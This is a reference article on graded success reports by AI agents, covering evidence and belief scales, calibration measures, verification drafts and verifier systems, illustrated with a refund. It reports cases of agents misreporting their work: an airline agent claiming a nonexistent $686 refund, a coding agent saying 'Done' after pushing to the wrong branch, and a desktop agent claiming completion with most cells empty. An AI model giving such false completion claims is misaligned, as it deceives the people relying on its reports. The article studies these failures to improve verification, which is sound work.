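# Graded confidence reports by AI agents on whether their actions succeeded

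## What a graded success report is

A graded success report is a statement in which an AI agent, after acting, places the result on an ordered scale of grades instead of answering yes or no. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools (commands, web pages, calls to online services) over several steps. It might refund a payment, move a file or repair a program, and it usually ends with a message saying, in effect, that the task is done. The verifier is the person, program or model that receives the message and has to decide whether to accept the claim or check it. Grades help the verifier only if each one has a fixed meaning and actions given higher grades succeed more often.

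### A refund, and what "done" can mean

Suppose an online shop has promised a customer a refund by a certain date and asks its agent to issue it. A report of "done" from the agent could mean any of five things.

| Level | What has happened | Where one could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sent | The agent's request went out to the payment service | The agent's own log |
| 2. Accepted | The service took the request on | The service's reply |
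| 3. Recorded | The refund's record shows the new status | The record, read back afterwards |
| 4. Paid | The money reached the customer | The customer's bank statement |
| 5. Paid in time | The money arrived by the promised date | The date on that statement |

In practice, these levels can be far apart. The payment company Stripe shows shops the status "Refunded" once it has started a refund, but this does not guarantee that the money has reached the customer, according to Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses*. The customer sees the credit roughly five to ten business days later, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. If the customer's account has closed, the bank sends the money back, which can take up to 30 days. For some payment methods, Stripe first has to ask the customer for bank details. For these methods, the status "succeeded" means only that Stripe expects the money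 to arrive, and the status changes back if the bank returns it.

The HTTP standard also distinguishes levels 2 and 3. Reply code 200 means that a request has succeeded, while 202 means that the server has accepted the request but not finished processing it. The server may never act on a request that gets a 202, and the standard describes the code as "intentionally noncommittal". An agent that treats both codes as success has merged the two levels before it writes its report.

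An agent that ends its run a minute after sending the request cannot have seen the customer get paid. Even if it is right about everything it saw, the customer may still not get the money. In worse cases, even the record contradicts the agent's claim. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database had no trace of one. Advani calls this false success, meaning a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts, and agents often make such claims.

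With a yes-or-no report, the agent has to pick one line in the table and say which side of it the refund fell on, usually without naming the line. The report also hides how confident the agent is, because an agent that thinks success is barely more likely than not writes the same "done" as one that has read the record back.

### Outcome, confidence and evidence

Adding levels fixes only part of this, because a report can include the outcome the agent claims, how sure the agent is, and what it checked.

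The first two should be reported separately, because a single scale from low to high confidence can't represent an obvious failure. If the payment service declines the refund, the agent can be about as certain as it ever gets that the refund failed. Reporting "low confidence" would then be false, and reporting "high confidence" without the outcome would mislead the shop into thinking the refund went through.

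Advani faced this problem with AI judges, which are models that read an agent's run and decide whether it succeeded. Each judge returned a true-or-false field for completion and a separate number for confidence, and Advani combined the two into one score for suspected false success. "Not completed" at confidence 0.95 scores 0.95, while "completed" at confidence 0.95 scores 0.05. The confidence field alone would not distinguish these two verdicts. The same arithmetic applies when an agent reports on its own actions, which these judges were not doing.

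When there are only two outcomes, a single probability of success can express both the verdict and the agent's confidence in it, since "2%" is a confident no. But it cannot distinguish an agent that checked and found mixed evidence from one that never checked, because both might report 50%.

That difference belongs in a field for evidence. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a session in which a coding agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The push had gone to a different branch (a separate line of the code) from the one the user was waiting on. The tests were real and so was the push, and neither established that the work had been delivered. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of completion should name the object it concerns, the conditions under which the agent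 checked it, the record that supports it, and what remains unverified. They have not tested whether such reports change what readers decide. For the refund, a report along these lines might read:

> Stripe accepted the refund for order 1182, and its status is "pending". I'm fairly confident the customer will have the money by the 14th. I read the refund record back once, but I haven't checked whether the money reached the bank.

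Some recent verifier designs also keep these matters separate. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system for checking agents that operate a computer, marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and the agent's own completion message is never enough for "met". *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) divides the outcomes of a check more finely: the condition holds, the check refuted it, the environment did not allow a check, or the check itself broke down. Separate fields record the basis (a record or the state of the world) and the strength of the evidence. Giving a broken check its own value matters because otherwise a timeout while reading the refund record looks like a failed refund.

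A scale can therefore grade how sure the agent is that it succeeded (a belief grade) or what it checked, such as "read the record back" (an evidence grade). The verifier can compare a single evidence grade with the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps and their results, to see whether the read-back took place. It can't test a single belief grade this way, because a failure after "fairly sure" doesn't show that the grade was wrong. It needs many reports to judge whether the agent's sureness is informative. However, the check behind an evidence grade can be real but concern the wrong thing, as in the misdirected push. *ElectrolyteMD-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that run molecular simulations, scores evidence and outcome separately for a similar reason. An agent can keep good records and still overstate its claim, or it can honestly report a limited result.

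### Ordered levels are not quantities

The five refund levels form an ordinal scale, meaning that their order matters but the distances between them need not be equal. The term comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, and the classic example is mineral hardness, where minerals are ranked without establishing how much harder one is than another. Probabilities have equal steps, so the step from 60% to 70% is as large as the step from 80% to 90%. A shop can also multiply a 10% chance of failure by the cost of a failure, but it can't do this with "fairly sure" until someone has counted how often "fairly sure" turns out right.

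Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that any numbering of an ordinal scale is as good as any other if it keeps the order. But changing the numbering can change which of two averages is higher. Suppose agent A handles three refunds, of which one reaches level 5 and two stay at level 1, while agent B's three reach levels 2, 2 and 1. A averages 2.33, higher than B's 1.67. But a shop owner might think the biggest step is getting the service to accept the request, and number the same five levels 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9. A then averages 3.67, lower than B's 4.33. The median refund stays at the same level under both numberings, "sent" for A and "accepted" for B.

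Stevens did not want to ban averages on such scales. He granted that they often lead to useful results, but held that they err to the extent that the steps are unequal. Statisticians have argued over his scheme ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Anyone summarizing success reports can easily avoid this dispute by counting the reports at each level. "Forty paid, three only sent" is more useful to a shop than "average grade 3.8" because it shows that three customers may be waiting.

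### Calibration and discrimination, on ten reports

How much weight an agent's confidence deserves depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of cases that succeed. If an agent is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the refunds it rates as 80% likely to have worked did work. Discrimination is how well the agent gives successes higher confidence than failures, regardless of the exact numbers.

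Here are ten invented reports from one agent, with what later turned out to be true.

| Stated confidence | Reports | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a term from signal detection) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one success and one failure are drawn at random, the success has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs. The four successes at 90% beat all three failures, for 12 wins. Each of the three successes at 80% beats the two failures at 40% and ties with the one at 80%, which adds 7.5. The AUROC is 19.5 / 21, or 0.93.

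**Expected calibration error** (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, taken over groups of reports with similar confidence and weighted by group size. The gaps are 0.10 in the 90% group (all succeeded), 0.05 in the 80% group (three in four succeeded) and 0.40 in the 40% group (none did), so ECE = (4 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.40) / 10 = 0.14. A perfect score is zero. ECE also depends on how the reports are grouped. Merging the 80% and 90% groups lowers it to 0.10 with no change in the reports, because the agent's slight overconfidence at 80% cancels part of its underconfidence at 90%.

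**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A success reported at 90% has a squared difference of 0.01, and the failure reported at 80% has one of 0.64. The mean over the ten reports is 0.11. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and an agent gets its best expected score by stating the true probabilities.

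A second agent handles the same ten refunds and writes "70%" every time. Seven of the ten succeed, so it is perfectly calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses this case to show that calibration is a property of a set of predictions and doesn't identify which individual ones are right. A third agent keeps the first agent's ordering but inflates every number, writing 99%, 98% and 90% in place of 90%, 80% and 40%.

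| Agent | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% or 40% | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Always 70% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99%, 98% or 90% | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The agent that always writes 70% has the best ECE. Its reports let the shop plan for three failures in ten but don't help find them. A shop with time to check six refunds would catch all three failures if it started with the first agent's lowest grades. With a constant 70%, it would have to pick at random and would catch 1.8 on average. The inflated agent's grades would be just as useful for choosing what to check, but they would badly mislead anyone who took its 90% literally. One of these scores is therefore rarely enough on its own.

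AUROC uses only the order of the reports, so it works directly on grades such as "low", "medium" and "high". ECE and the Brier score are calculated from numbers, so someone must first assign a number to each grade.

### Before, during and after the run

An agent can estimate its chance of success before, during or after a run, and each estimate informs a different decision. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes all three for coding work. Before the run, the estimating agent sees the task and can read the existing code but cannot change or run anything, and its estimate helps decide whether to commit resources. During the run, it sees the work so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and its estimate helps decide whether to stop or call a person. Afterwards, it sees the finished change in place, and its estimate helps decide whether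 to accept the work or send it for review. The estimates came from a separate agent built on the same model as the one that did the work, so they were closer to a colleague's opinion than to a self-report.

For the refund, the early estimate would rest on evidence such as the order and the payment method, and the late one on the status read back from Stripe. These estimates should not be pooled. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, require calibration at each checkpoint separately, since pooling can let underconfidence early in a run mask overconfidence later. The later checkpoints also cover fewer runs, because some runs end before reaching them. Confidence in a step also differs from confidence in the run, because every call can go through without error while the refund is applied to the wrong order.

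Only the estimate made after the action is a success report, and when outcomes are slow, it is still partly a forecast. When a refund run ends, the agent can state as fact that it read the record back, but it can only predict whether the customer will have the money by the promised date. Anyone who scores the report has to decide when to check the outcome, because a refund that counts as a success on the day its status changes can count as a failure a month later.

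## Report formats and what their levels mean

The programs that run agents already record outcomes in fixed formats. These records are separate from the agent's closing message, but the agent may rely on them when writing it, and a verifier can read them afterwards.

### One flag for errors

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for connecting models to other software. Servers use it to offer models tools for querying databases, calling online services or running computations (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026).

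Model Context Protocol's *Errors* describes two ways to report a failed call. A tool error is an otherwise normal result with the field `isError` set to true, which the model can read and try to recover from. A protocol error is a separate kind of response that never reaches the model. A proposal to clarify the protocol's rules classifies online service failures, invalid inputs and breaches of business rules as tool errors. One of its examples is a request to book a flight on a past date. The model cannot correct the date if the mistake is returned as a protocol error.

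The error flag is useful to a model deciding whether to retry, but it is a poor report of whether the action succeeded. A refund call can return without an error whether the refund is still "pending" or has reached the customer's bank. If the server times out while waiting for the payment service, it can set the flag even though the refund may have gone through.

The flag also covers only one call. The protocol's July 2026 revision removed sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives out a handle, which later calls pass back as an ordinary argument. An agent following a refund from "pending" to "paid" has to look it up again, and each lookup has its own flag.

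### The Agent Action Capsule

*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) proposes a much more detailed record of a single agent action, called a capsule. SCITT is a working group on auditable logs at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. Mih submitted the proposal as an individual, and it is a draft, not a standard. Version 04, from August 2026, expires on 1 March 2027 and is still unpolished. For example, one section allows three kinds of approver for an action, but a later one lists only two.

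Each capsule describes the action's effect with one of five states. The refund examples here are illustrations.

| State | Meaning | Digest of the response | For the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Intended but not sent | Must be absent | The agent has chosen the order and amount |
| Dispatched | Sent, with no result observed | Must be absent | The request has gone out |
| Confirmed | Result observed | Required | The payment service has replied |
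| Failed | Attempted, with a reported failure | Optional | The service declined the refund |
| Reverted | An earlier effect undone | No fixed rule | The bank sent the money back |

The first three states form an order, but "failed" and "reverted" branch off from it. A shop that sets a rule such as "accept anything above dispatched" therefore also has to decide how to handle those two.

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text, and changing one character of the text changes the fingerprint. Under Mih's rule, the software that writes the capsule may not use "confirmed" without including a digest of the response it observed, and a verifier must reject a "confirmed" capsule that lacks one. The capsule leaves out the response because it may be sensitive, but anyone who later obtains the response can recompute the digest and check whether it matches.

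Mih goes too far in concluding that a producer "cannot present an attempt as a completion". The basic check requires only a well-formed digest and doesn't examine the reply it was computed from. A program could therefore pass with a digest of an invented reply, or of a real reply marked "pending". For the refund, "confirmed" may mean only that the payment service accepted the request.

A second field grades each report by what reported the effect. The higher grade, `gate_executed`, means the action went through a gate (a checkpoint between the agent and the outside service) and the gate's software observed the effect directly. The lower grade, `runtime_claimed`, means the gate only gave its verdict, and the program running the agent then reported that the action was complete. The grade must be absent while an action is only planned, because there is no claim to grade yet. It is required once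 the request is sent, even if the action then fails.

Mih expects other people to add grades, perhaps for confirmation by an independent sensor or by secure hardware. Whoever adds a grade must state where it ranks relative to the existing two. A verifier that doesn't recognize a grade must treat it as no stronger than `runtime_claimed`, or in Mih's words, "unknown never grades up". As a result, a verifier with old software will treat a sensor's confirmation as a bare claim and may repeat a check unnecessarily. Letting unknown grades rank higher would be worse, because anyone could gain trust by inventing a label.

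The capsule also separates the reason an action ended from what is known about its effect. An action can time out before or after its request is sent. The reason is the same in both cases, but the action may have had an effect only if the request was sent. If a shop treats a timeout after sending a refund request as a failed refund and tries again, it could pay the customer twice. Mih similarly distinguishes an action that "failed", where the state is known, from one that "errored", where the program stopped before finishing and may have left something half done.

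Two further rules would help anyone studying how reliable the grades are. First, software that follows the draft must write a capsule for every verdict, including refusals and timeouts, because a trail of successes alone can't show that the gate ever stopped anything or how often each grade is right. Second, the software must not edit a capsule after writing it. If the bank returns the money three weeks later, a new capsule records this and refers to the original, which still reads "confirmed", so a verifier that reads only the original will miss the change.

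In version 02, from July 2026, Mih used the same five states and the same two grades. That version placed each capsule inside a signed statement. In version 04, a capsule has an identity computed from its own content, and several parties can sign that identity without changing it. Version 04 also adds a scale for evidence from the other party to an exchange, which for a refund could be the payment company:

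- only the initiator's signed half is present;
- the other party has acknowledged receipt;
- both parties' evidence covers the result.

Mih keeps this scale separate from the one for how securely a log stores the record, because a record can be high on one and low on the other. For example, both parties may have signed a record that nobody has placed in a public log. A verifier works out the highest level that the capsule supports and reports any higher claim as an overclaim. To do this, it checks only for a well-formed reference to the other party's record and a mark indicating that the record covers the result. It doesn't verify the other party's signature, which requires a separate check.

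### Three neighboring drafts

*Execution Outcome Attestation for AI Agents and Automated Systems* (Morrow and Sogomonian, 2026) begins with a factory-style control system that receives a new configuration. The affected service fails to restart, but the operator gets a success message because the command was sent. As a remedy, the paper proposes an execution receipt, a signed record that links a particular request to the outcome the system claims.

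The receipt includes a status, but each agent can word it freely. One agent might write "done" and another "applied", and a verifier would have no way to rank them. The receipt also solves the restart problem only if the system issues it for the restart check, since a signed receipt for the command would repeat the misleading success message. Morrow and Sogomonian leave the recipient to compare the claimed outcome with the requested one, and they accept that outside evidence won't always be available. Their draft expired on 6 October 2026.

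*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the IETF's RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures) working group, defines ordered levels for rating a machine and its software, but not the outcome of an action. A verifier judges up to eight aspects of a system, such as its hardware, its configuration and the programs it has loaded, and places each judgment in one of four tiers: affirming, warning, contraindicated (explicitly untrustworthy) or none. The draft has more standing than Mih's individual submission because it is a working group document, but it isn't a standard either, and its May 2026 version expired on 19 November.

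The verifier writes each judgment as a whole number. Standard codes from 2 to 31 are affirming, 32 to 95 are warnings, and 96 to 127 are contraindicated. Within a tier, each number stands for a reason. For configuration, 32 means known vulnerabilities and 36 means that the verifier couldn't see some security-relevant parts. Averaging these numbers would be the kind of mistake Stevens described. An approved configuration (2) and an unacceptable one (96) average 49, which is in the warning tier even though neither judgment was a warning.

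The "none" tier, which is not the bottom of the scale, has three codes. Code 0 means the evidence was insufficient, and the recipient should treat it exactly like a missing judgment. Code 1 means the evidence contained something the verifier couldn't evaluate, and code −1 means the verifier malfunctioned.

Voit and colleagues also include a code only if it could change what the recipient does. The same test would keep a scale for success reports short. For example, a shop that treats "accepted" and "recorded" refunds the same way doesn't need both levels.

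The third draft, Krausz's *The verification.\* Constraint Family* (2026), includes a numerical confidence. It covers factual claims that an agent relies on before it acts, so only its design carries over to success reports. A receipt contains a verdict on the claim, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the result of an adversarial test, in which someone tries to refute the claim. A published table turns these into "act" or "halt", and the result is "halt" regardless of confidence if nobody has run the adversarial test. The table also sets the confidence threshold, and every receipt contains a digest of the table, so the issuer can't change the threshold unnoticed.

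Krausz requires issuers to publish the dataset they used for calibration, with its version, the random seed and the scoring method. But the receipt's calibration field is optional, and Krausz's sample receipt gives a confidence of 0.91 but omits the field. Someone who has only that receipt can't tell which data the 0.91 refers to. As an example of good practice, Krausz offers software that reproduces a score of 57.6% on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims. That score doesn't establish that claims rated 0.91 are true 91% of the time, and a shop could learn very little from it about refunds.

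An agent that reports "90% sure" after a refund needs the same kind of label, identifying the actions, agent version and period the figure comes from. Krausz gives calibration its own expiry date, which makes sense for agents because a new model can make old counts misleading. Mih's capsules have an optional identifier for the agent's configuration, which would help here because it should change along with the model or its policies.

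### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key signed a record and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the holder had authority to act, a question Mih leaves to the recipient. Placing the record in a public, append-only log makes it harder to omit or backdate. Linking each record to the one before it exposes later edits, but Sokolov (2026) points out in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* that this doesn't stop someone from cutting off the end of the chain or showing different chains to different people.

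None of this shows that the customer has the money. Sokolov says that an assertion of success is still a claim if there is no independently observable evidence of the effect. The airline agent that Advani described could have put a valid signature on its message about the $686 refund.

Mih acknowledges the same limit. "Confirmed" proves that the software recorded a response, but the response can be false. If an attacker intercepts the request and returns a fake success message, software that is working correctly will record "confirmed" for a refund that never took place. The remedy is a later record from an independent source that contradicts the first.

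Signatures do protect against other problems. In Sokolov's payment example, a person authorizes an agent to pay one supplier up to a fixed amount. The record includes digests of the authorization, the instruction and the payment service's result, and a reference to evidence about the machine. If someone later swaps in a different result, its digest won't match the one in the record. The recipient can also check whether the supplier and the amount were within the authorization.

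Sokolov tested the machine's side of this with an open-source verifier and an emulated security chip. With approved software, the verifier gave the affirming code 2 for loaded programs. When the software's measurements differed from the approved ones, it gave a warning code for those programs and an overall rating of contraindicated. When Sokolov changed one byte of the signed evidence, the verifier rejected every aspect. The trial didn't test whether a reported payment had happened.

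### Systems in which only a verifier can mark success

Two research systems don't let the part of the agent that acts decide whether its actions succeeded. One, described in *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is for agents that operate desktop programs. It divides a task into requirements and marks each one pending, verified or invalidated. The planning and acting modules can propose that a requirement is met, but only the verifier module can change its mark.

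In one run, the agent appeared to have exported an image from a document. The verifier found no such file and left the requirement pending until the image was on disk. In another, the agent had to enter the host cities of three conference series over seven years, 21 cells in all. It claimed to have finished when only 8 cells were filled, and a final audit kept the task open.

"Verified" can rest on different kinds of evidence, however. The verifier can run one of seven kinds of probe, such as searching a file, reading the browser's address or inspecting spreadsheet cells. A clear probe result overrides the verifier's reading of the screen, but if the probe is inconclusive, the verifier falls back on that reading. Both routes lead to the same mark, so readers have to check the log to find out how strong the evidence was.

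Wu and colleagues compared the verifier with one that used only screenshots, on 354 runs that a benchmark's own checker had scored. The full verifier recognized 81% of the successful runs, and the screenshot-only one recognized 67%. Their F1 scores, which combine this share with the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, were 0.76 and 0.70. This implies that only about 72% of the runs the full verifier accepted had succeeded, so its "verified" mark, though better than the agent's word, would have been wrong more than a quarter of the time on this benchmark.

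The probes also had weaknesses. In 100 cases where the two verifiers disagreed partway through a task, a review found the full verifier right in 63 and the screenshot verifier right in 31, with 6 unclear. Some of the full verifier's mistakes came from outdated information, and others from probes that matched something only related to the goal.

The same level name can mean different things in different systems, which can mislead anyone who combines their records. StructAgent's code uses "reverted" for a requirement that the verifier has invalidated, while in Mih's capsule the word means that a real effect was undone. A shop that merged the two under one label would confuse requirements with doubtful evidence with payments that had been refunded.

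Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, give their verifier an explicit "unknown". Their system plans a series of tool calls and treats each result the user asked for as a separate item. For example, a request for Monday's weather in Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's in Nice, has three items. Each call can complete only one item, so the system can't count an old forecast as a new one.

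After a call that should deliver a result, fixed checks confirm that the right tool ran successfully and that its inputs came from valid sources. A language model then compares the record with the request and outputs "supported", "contradicted" or "unknown", along with the evidence for that label. A forecast for the wrong city should get "contradicted", even if the tool reported success. Missing, ambiguous or insufficient evidence should get "unknown". The item is complete only if the checks pass and the label is "supported".

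The system also counts a malformed answer from the verifier as "unknown", so "unknown" can mean either that evidence is lacking or that the check broke. Voit and colleagues keep the two cases apart. The planner doesn't need this distinction, or even the one between "unknown" and "contradicted", because it makes a new plan in all of these cases. A shop handling refunds would want both distinctions, because it would have to correct a refund marked "contradicted", look again at one marked "unknown", and repair a broken check.

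These rules govern the system's records, but its closing message may not follow them. Shrestha and colleagues instruct the model to report only accepted results as complete, but the software checks only the reply's format, so the agent could still write "done" about an item marked "unknown". The verifier also runs after the call, too late to stop a refund to the wrong customer, and nobody has audited how often it errs. Removing it lowered scores on four benchmarks by 1.6 to 2.7 points, but only one of the drops was clearly distinguishable from chance. The benchmarks measured task success, so these results provide little evidence about whether the verifier made the records more accurate.

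### Evidence grades, belief grades and an older scale

Most of these formats grade evidence or record a verdict. Of the ones above, only Krausz's has a field for how sure someone is.

| Format | Levels | What a level expresses | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP error flag | Error or no error | Reported outcome of one call | The tool's server |
| Mih, effect state | Planned to reverted | Outcome and evidence mixed | Software that writes the capsule |
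| Mih, who vouches | Claimed or observed at the gate | Evidence | Software that writes the capsule |
| Voit and colleagues | Four tiers | Trust in a machine | A verifier |
| Krausz, confidence | 0 to 1 | Belief in a factual claim | An outside issuer |
| StructAgent | Pending, verified, invalidated | Verdict on a requirement | A verifier |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Supported, contradicted, unknown | Verdict on the evidence | Fixed checks and a model |

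An agent's confidence that an action succeeded can reasonably differ from the strength of its evidence. Suppose that 98 in 100 of a shop's card refunds reach the customer on time. An agent that has just sent one could be very sure of success without reading anything back, by relying on the base rate (the share of all such refunds that succeed). The same agent could read back a refund marked "succeeded" and still doubt it, because the status can change later for that payment method. A verifier that sees only the evidence grade misses what the agent knows about the payment method.

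The two kinds of grade also give agents different incentives when a shop requires a certain grade. If the shop accepts only reports that say "very sure", the easiest way for an agent to comply is to write those words, whereas an agent has to perform a read-back to meet a requirement that one appear in the trajectory for each refund.

Military intelligence has long used a scale with two axes, often called the Admiralty code. A letter grades the source from A (reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source whose reliability nobody can judge. A number grades the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information whose truth nobody can judge. F and 6 indicate ignorance rather than the worst quality, much like code 0 in the RATS draft. A source that has never reported before should therefore get F rather than E, which is for sources with a record of false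 reports.

If the code were applied to agents, the letter would describe an agent's track record over many reports, and the number would describe how well other information supports a particular report, so the two axes don't exactly match belief and evidence. But the code has the same practical problem of getting people to fill in two fields independently.

Studies suggest that users find it hard to rate a source and its information independently. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), in *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment*, examined ratings from US Army intelligence work and found that most paired matching levels on the two scales, such as B with 2. Some matching is natural, since good sources may provide good information more often, but the second rating then adds little. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*,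 found that officers differed widely in the probabilities they attached to the same rating. When they judged whether a report was true, they gave more weight to the information's grade than to the source's.

These were people, and agents may behave differently. But a shop can easily check for the same problem by counting how often each evidence grade appears with each belief grade. If nearly every refund with a read-back is graded "very likely" and nearly every one without is graded "unlikely", the belief grade is probably just a copy of the evidence grade. Software could also fill in the evidence grade from the trajectory, leaving the agent to supply only its belief.

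### A five-level scale for the refund

The scale below is this reference's illustration, and nobody has tested it on agents. Each level describes how strong the agent's checks were, regardless of what they found, so an agent can report strong evidence that a refund was declined.

| Evidence level | What the agent has | Test for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request logged | A record of its own request | The trajectory contains a refund call with the right order and amount |
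| 2. Reply received | The payment service's reply | The reply answers that call and gives a status or a reason for refusal |
| 3. Record read back | The refund's record, from a later lookup | The lookup came after the reply, and the refund number, order and amount match |
| 4. Outside evidence of payment | Word from the customer or the customer's bank | The evidence comes from neither the agent nor the payment service and concerns the same refund |
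| 5. Outside evidence of the date | The date on which the money arrived | The outside evidence includes the date, which the verifier compares with the promised one |

The agent reports the highest level whose test it can pass. A verifier that can't reproduce that test lowers the grade to the highest level it can reproduce, as Mih's verifiers do with overclaims. The tests require order numbers and amounts because otherwise a genuine lookup of a different refund would count as level 3.

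The report has three fields besides the evidence level. The first states the outcome the agent claims. The second lists any check the agent tried but couldn't complete, with the reason, and is blank if the agent didn't try one. This "unable to check" value isn't ranked among the evidence levels. The third gives the agent's belief that the customer will have the money by the promised date. It always concerns that one event, so the shop can later mark it right or wrong.

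| Situation | Outcome claimed | Evidence | Unable to check | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card refund, record reads "succeeded" | Recorded | 3 | | Very likely |
| Same record, but this payment method can reverse it | Recorded | 3 | | Likely |
| Service accepted the request, lookup timed out | Accepted | 2 | Level 3, timeout | Likely |
| Service declined, record reads "failed" | Failed | 3 | | Very unlikely |

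The first two rows have the same outcome and evidence, so the shop can tell which refund to recheck only from the belief field. The evidence in the last row is as strong as in the first, but the refund almost certainly won't arrive.

Levels 4 and 5 will usually need a second report days later, which should refer to the first without changing it. A shop that never hears from customers or their banks could drop both levels, since neither level would ever affect what it does.

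The belief words have no fixed probabilities yet. To assign them, the shop would have to count how often reports using each word turned out to be correct, preferably separately for each evidence level. Five belief words and five levels make 25 groups, and many of them would be nearly empty with a few hundred refunds.

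## The mathematics of reading and calibrating a grade

Suppose the shop has done this counting for one field of the report, the agent's belief that the customer will have the money by the promised date. The shop has 400 reports, each with one of four grades, and knows how every refund turned out. These data are invented, and the agent in the example is a poor one.

| Grade | Reports | Succeeded | Success rate | 95% interval |
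|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 200 | 140 | 70% | 63–76% |
| Likely | 100 | 55 | 55% | 45–64% |
| Doubtful | 60 | 24 | 40% | 29–53% |
| Unlikely | 40 | 6 | 15% | 7–29% |

The simplest way to read a grade is as the share of actions given that grade that succeeded. If 70% of the actions an agent graded "very likely" succeeded, the grade means a 70% chance of success, whatever the agent meant by it. Agents tend to overestimate their own success, so a figure guessed from the everyday sense of the words would probably be too high.

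### How much the counts establish

Forty reports give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The intervals in the table come from a Beta posterior, a distribution over the success rates that could have produced the counts. The shop starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then weights each rate by how probable it makes the observed counts. With s successes and f failures, the posterior is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). For "unlikely" this is Beta(7, 35), which puts 95% of its weight between 7% and 29%.

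*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Beta interval for small samples over the textbook interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors. If an agent has used a grade three times and succeeded each time, the textbook interval has zero width, as if the true rate were certainly 100%, while the Beta interval runs from 40% to 99%. Even with 100 cases, the textbook intervals in the paper's simulations contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

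In their simple form, both methods assume that the cases are independent. If the payment service breaks down one afternoon and causes thirty refunds to fail, those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty, and the real uncertainty is greater than the table shows.

Good agents are harder to measure in one respect, because they rarely fail. If 98% of refunds succeed, 200 reports contain about four failures, which the shop has to spread over four grades. *The Verification Tax* (2026) puts the smallest difference in error rates that a test can reliably detect at about 2√(ε(1 − ε)/n), where ε is the error rate and n is the number of cases. For a 2% error rate and 200 cases, this is about two percentage points, as large as the error rate. The smallest detectable difference in calibration shrinks more slowly, with the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

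### When two grades come out in the wrong order

In this history, the success rates fall in the same order as the grades, but with only 60 reports in a group, the order could easily have been different. If 36 of the 60 "doubtful" refunds had succeeded, the rate for "doubtful" would be 60%, above the 55% for "likely", and a shop using the raw rates would trust an agent more when it expressed doubt.

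Isotonic regression corrects success rates that are out of order with the grades. It finds the rates closest to the observed ones that never fall as the grade rises, measuring closeness by squared error weighted by the number of reports in each grade. The usual procedure is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) traces back to work from the 1950s. The algorithm starts with each grade in its own group. Wherever a lower group has a higher rate than the group above it, the algorithm merges the two and uses their pooled rate, repeating until the rates are in order.

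In the altered history, "likely" and "doubtful" merge at 91 successes in 160, or 57%. This is between the neighboring grades' rates of 70% and 15%, so the algorithm stops. If "very likely" had succeeded only 110 times in 200, or 55%, its rate would have been below the merged group's, and the algorithm would have merged all three grades at 201 in 360, or 56%.

Merging two grades means the counts don't yet support treating them differently. It can also hide a real difference between them. If an agent writes "doubtful" mostly after careful checks that turned up small problems, its "doubtful" refunds could succeed more often than its "likely" ones. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that isotonic regression gives suboptimal results when the true relation isn't monotonic.

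*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that, on the data used for fitting, accept-or-reject decisions based on the fitted rates do at least as well as decisions based on the original numbers, however the two kinds of mistake are weighted. This guarantee does not extend to new data. For new cases, *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected calibration error shrinks toward zero as the history grows, for any distribution of yes-or-no outcomes. The bound on this error is roughly proportional to the inverse sixth root of the number of cases, so halving it would take about 64 times as much data.

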